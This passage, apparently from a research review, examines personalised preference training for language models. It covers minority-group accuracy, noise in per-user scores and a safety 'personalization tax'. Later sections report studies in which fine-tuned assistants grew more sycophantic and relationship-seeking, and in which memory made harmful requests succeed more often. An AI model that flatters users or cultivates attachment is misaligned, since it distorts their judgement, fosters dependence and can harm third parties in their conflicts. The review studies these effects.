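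*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in two larger simulated populations. In the PersonalLLM dataset, it defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support from the rest. In the DSP dataset, each user has one of five types of preference, and the minority is made up of three types, each held by 5% of users.

| Method | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
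| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| VPL | 86.7% | 50.3% | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| GPO | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| User embedding | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| User embedding, minority weighted more heavily | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

On PersonalLLM, GPO was slightly more accurate than the shared model for the majority but 23 points less accurate for the minority. Its overall accuracy was only 2.6 points lower, so the average doesn't reflect most of the minority's loss. User embeddings helped the minority far more than the majority on both datasets, but a gap of 9 to 19 points remained.

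PAFO, the paper's proposed method, first trains a specialist model for each group. It then trains a single combined model with user embeddings to reproduce each specialist's predictions on that group's choices. Once trained, the combined model doesn't need to know a user's group. On PersonalLLM, the minority specialist reached 86.7% on its own group but only 74.5% on the majority. The combined model recovered less than a third of the specialist's advantage for the minority, without any loss for the majority.

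Zhao and colleagues argue that simpler remedies help one group at the other's expense. Heavier weighting did this on DSP, but on PersonalLLM it improved accuracy for both groups. The published percentages for PersonalLLM are consistent with a test set containing 300 minority choices. If that is the size, PAFO's lead over heavier weighting on that set would be five choices.

### Low scores that come from chance

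With real people, a low score can mean that the model has missed a preference or that the person chooses inconsistently. Someone who chooses at random will score about 50% under any model. Someone who consistently holds a minority view but slips 20% of the time will score 20% under a shared model that follows the majority and 80% under the best personal model. Only the second person is badly served by the shared model, and researchers need a measure of self-consistency to tell the two apart.

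Small samples can also make a model appear to work very well for some users and fail others when it is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for every user, and each user has five test choices. By chance, about 16% of users will score 40% or less and another 17% will score 100%. Measuring one person's accuracy to within ten percentage points takes about 80 choices.

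Romanova and colleagues tested for this effect in their experiment on news categories. For each of the 323 users, they calculated how much accuracy fell when a random person's history replaced the user's own. They measured how unevenly this drop was spread across users with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the drop is the same size for everyone and approaches 1 if a single user accounts for all of it. For the smaller of two language models, the coefficient was 0.727, and a tenth of the users accounted for 46% of the total drop. This could mean that personal history matters a lot for a few people and hardly at all for the rest.

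A simulation tested this by assuming that every user had the same underlying effect. It kept each user's number of test articles but drew the results at random from all users' results. The simulated Gini coefficient was 0.720, almost the same as in the real data. For the larger model, the figures were 0.761 and 0.758.

The coefficient is so high because each user had only about five test articles. If swapping histories had the same one-in-five chance of changing the result for every article and every user, a third of users would still show no change in five articles (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the measured effect for the rest would be a multiple of 20 points.

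The true effect may still differ somewhat between users. The standard deviation of the effect across users was 35 points for the smaller model, compared with 32 in the simulation, and it exceeded the simulated value in all six training runs. If this excess is real, the true effects differ between users by roughly 15 points. The excess was significant in three of the six runs individually, before correction for multiple tests. Five articles per person are still far too few to identify which users benefit.

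A sound report of badly served users should therefore give the number of test choices per person and an interval around each person's score. It should also compare the spread of scores with the spread expected if the model worked equally well for everyone. To identify the users a model fails, researchers can select them using half of each person's choices and check the result on the other half, since low scores due to chance won't carry over.

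PRISM shows that real differences between people can be measured too poorly to use. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants. It found stable differences in how much people rewarded features such as length, but with a median of six conversations per person, it could estimate the weight each person gave these features only poorly. The most useful kind of personal information raised accuracy on held-out choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better shared model raised it by 1.11.

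Preference training may be a poor fit for people who ask for shorter answers. In the same study, participants generally rated longer answers higher, by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of length. But at least 7% had asked for a shorter answer in their written feedback, and these people gave length less weight in their other conversations. Someone who asked for shorter answers every time would, by the study's estimate, give length almost no weight. A shared model that learns to write long answers would suit this person less well than most, and a direct request might reveal the preference sooner than a handful of ratings would.

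### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fitting a model to one person's choices can also make it worse at what it has already learned. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned separate copies on individual users' choices. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

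Fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM made the model much better at predicting users' choices but substantially lowered its safety and reasoning scores. On TL;DR, whose annotators mostly agree with one another, fine-tuning didn't change the predictions or the scores much.

This test compares each copy with the original model, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning on narrow data of any kind. Training only on P-SOUPS, for example, may make a model worse at judging safety even without personalisation. Fine-tuning a shared model on the same choices would show how much of the loss comes from personalisation. Both datasets with large losses use simulated users, while the one with real people showed almost no loss. The test also scores only reward models, not the assistants trained with them. An assistant trained with a damaged reward model might become less safe, but a developer could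 prevent this by using a separate model to judge safety.

Two papers from 2026 tested the answers themselves, with mixed results. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared the same kind of assistant with and without memory of facts about the user. In most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often with memory, even though the memories were harmless. The increase was smallest for a system that stores abstract summaries and larger for systems that store detailed episodes.

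*CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, found the opposite. Giving models a structured profile of the student improved the average safety score of every model compared, with the largest gain for Claude. Both findings can be true, because knowing a student's circumstances can help a model notice what might harm that student, while friendly background details can make a harmful request look innocent. Neither experiment measured whether the answers suited users' preferences better, so neither shows that safety changes because fit improves.

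### Flattery, friendliness and specific advice

In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on people's choices changed how the assistants behaved. Kirk and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the assistants' conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. These were sycophancy (excessive agreement or unearned flattery), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences), specificity (concrete advice tailored to the situation), and opinionatedness (taking clear positions).

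The table compares the two fine-tuned assistants with the two others. The middle column gives the change in rating, out of 100, that went with one extra point of a trait when length and the other traits stayed the same. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Implied effect on rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 | +2.2 |
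| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear link | |

By this rough calculation, more specific answers added slightly more to the ratings than flattery and friendliness combined. However, these links are only correlations, because the experiment didn't vary the traits independently. People may have drawn friendlier replies from assistants they already liked.

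Kirk and colleagues combined the personal and shared models in this analysis, so the changes reflect preference training in general. The changes are not evidence that a user embedding makes an assistant more flattering than training on pooled choices does.

### Should a model fit immediate choices or later judgements?

If someone consistently rewards flattery, an assistant that flatters them fits their choices. Researchers disagree about whether those choices are the right target.

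One argument for respecting users' choices is that somebody else would otherwise decide for them. Dong and colleagues note that a small group of researchers and organisations now sets the goals for AI systems, and they see personalisation as a way to share that power. A company that overrode its users' choices for their own good would take back some of that power.

People can also have good reasons for their choices. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, often because they felt best understood by it or found it easiest to talk to. Feeling understood is a real benefit.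 Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A personal model could give each group what it wanted.

The opposing argument is that people's ratings can go up while their judgement gets worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Respect for the user's choice doesn't answer this objection, because some of the harm in such cases falls on the other person in the conflict, who had no say in the choice of assistant.

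In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant talked to it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to turn to it for personal advice as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant. They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different.

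The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers listed it in advance as an exploratory measure. They also picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, where agreement is most likely to do harm. Everyday use might have weaker effects over three weeks, but the study can't rule out stronger ones over a year.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared people's first impressions with their later ones. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than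 the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points, and the warmer versions were never clearly more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the warmer versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. After the month, they showed no benefit in emotional or social health. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less.

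These results support using longer-term measures without overruling participants' own judgments. Participants' own ratings at the end of the month differed from those a developer would have collected on the first day. A preference model trained on first-day choices would overestimate how much the same people will like a warm assistant later.

The trial also varied whether the assistant could draw on a person's earlier conversations. People scored its apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it over the month. This is a long test of one kind of personalisation, though the assistant remembered conversations rather than learning from recorded choices.

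Evidence over a full year is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 again about 12 months later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the study didn't assign companions at random, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to them more often. Nearly two thirds of the original group also didn't take part in the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

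**Choosing when to ask.** *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that quick judgements rely on what is easy to notice, such as fluent writing, while later ones can reflect how the advice turned out. A user who picks the more confidently written of two study plans today will know in a month whether it worked, so a rating collected then can include the result.

The wording of a question can change which answer people prefer, even without a delay. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), when asked only for their immediate preference, people favoured a model's original answers over those of a version fine-tuned with DPO. When asked for a preference that took self-discovery into account, they chose the fine-tuned answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A preference model trained on replies to one question would mispredict some replies to the other.

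*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a formal target called reflective endorsement, which evaluates a whole course of events by the preferences the person holds at a later time T and allows only limited regret. The paper acknowledges that someone has to make value judgements to choose T, how to ask the person and which parts of the past count. The choice of T matters because someone might resent a blunt answer after an hour, be grateful for it after a month and have forgotten it after a year.

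Users' later approval is also a poor measure of fit if the assistant has changed their preferences. In the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that using a warmer assistant increased people's wish for AI companionship, so asking only those users at the end would make the assistant look better suited to them than it was at the start. The problem would be reduced if each person used two assistants for several weeks, in random order, before choosing between them, because everyone would have experience with both.
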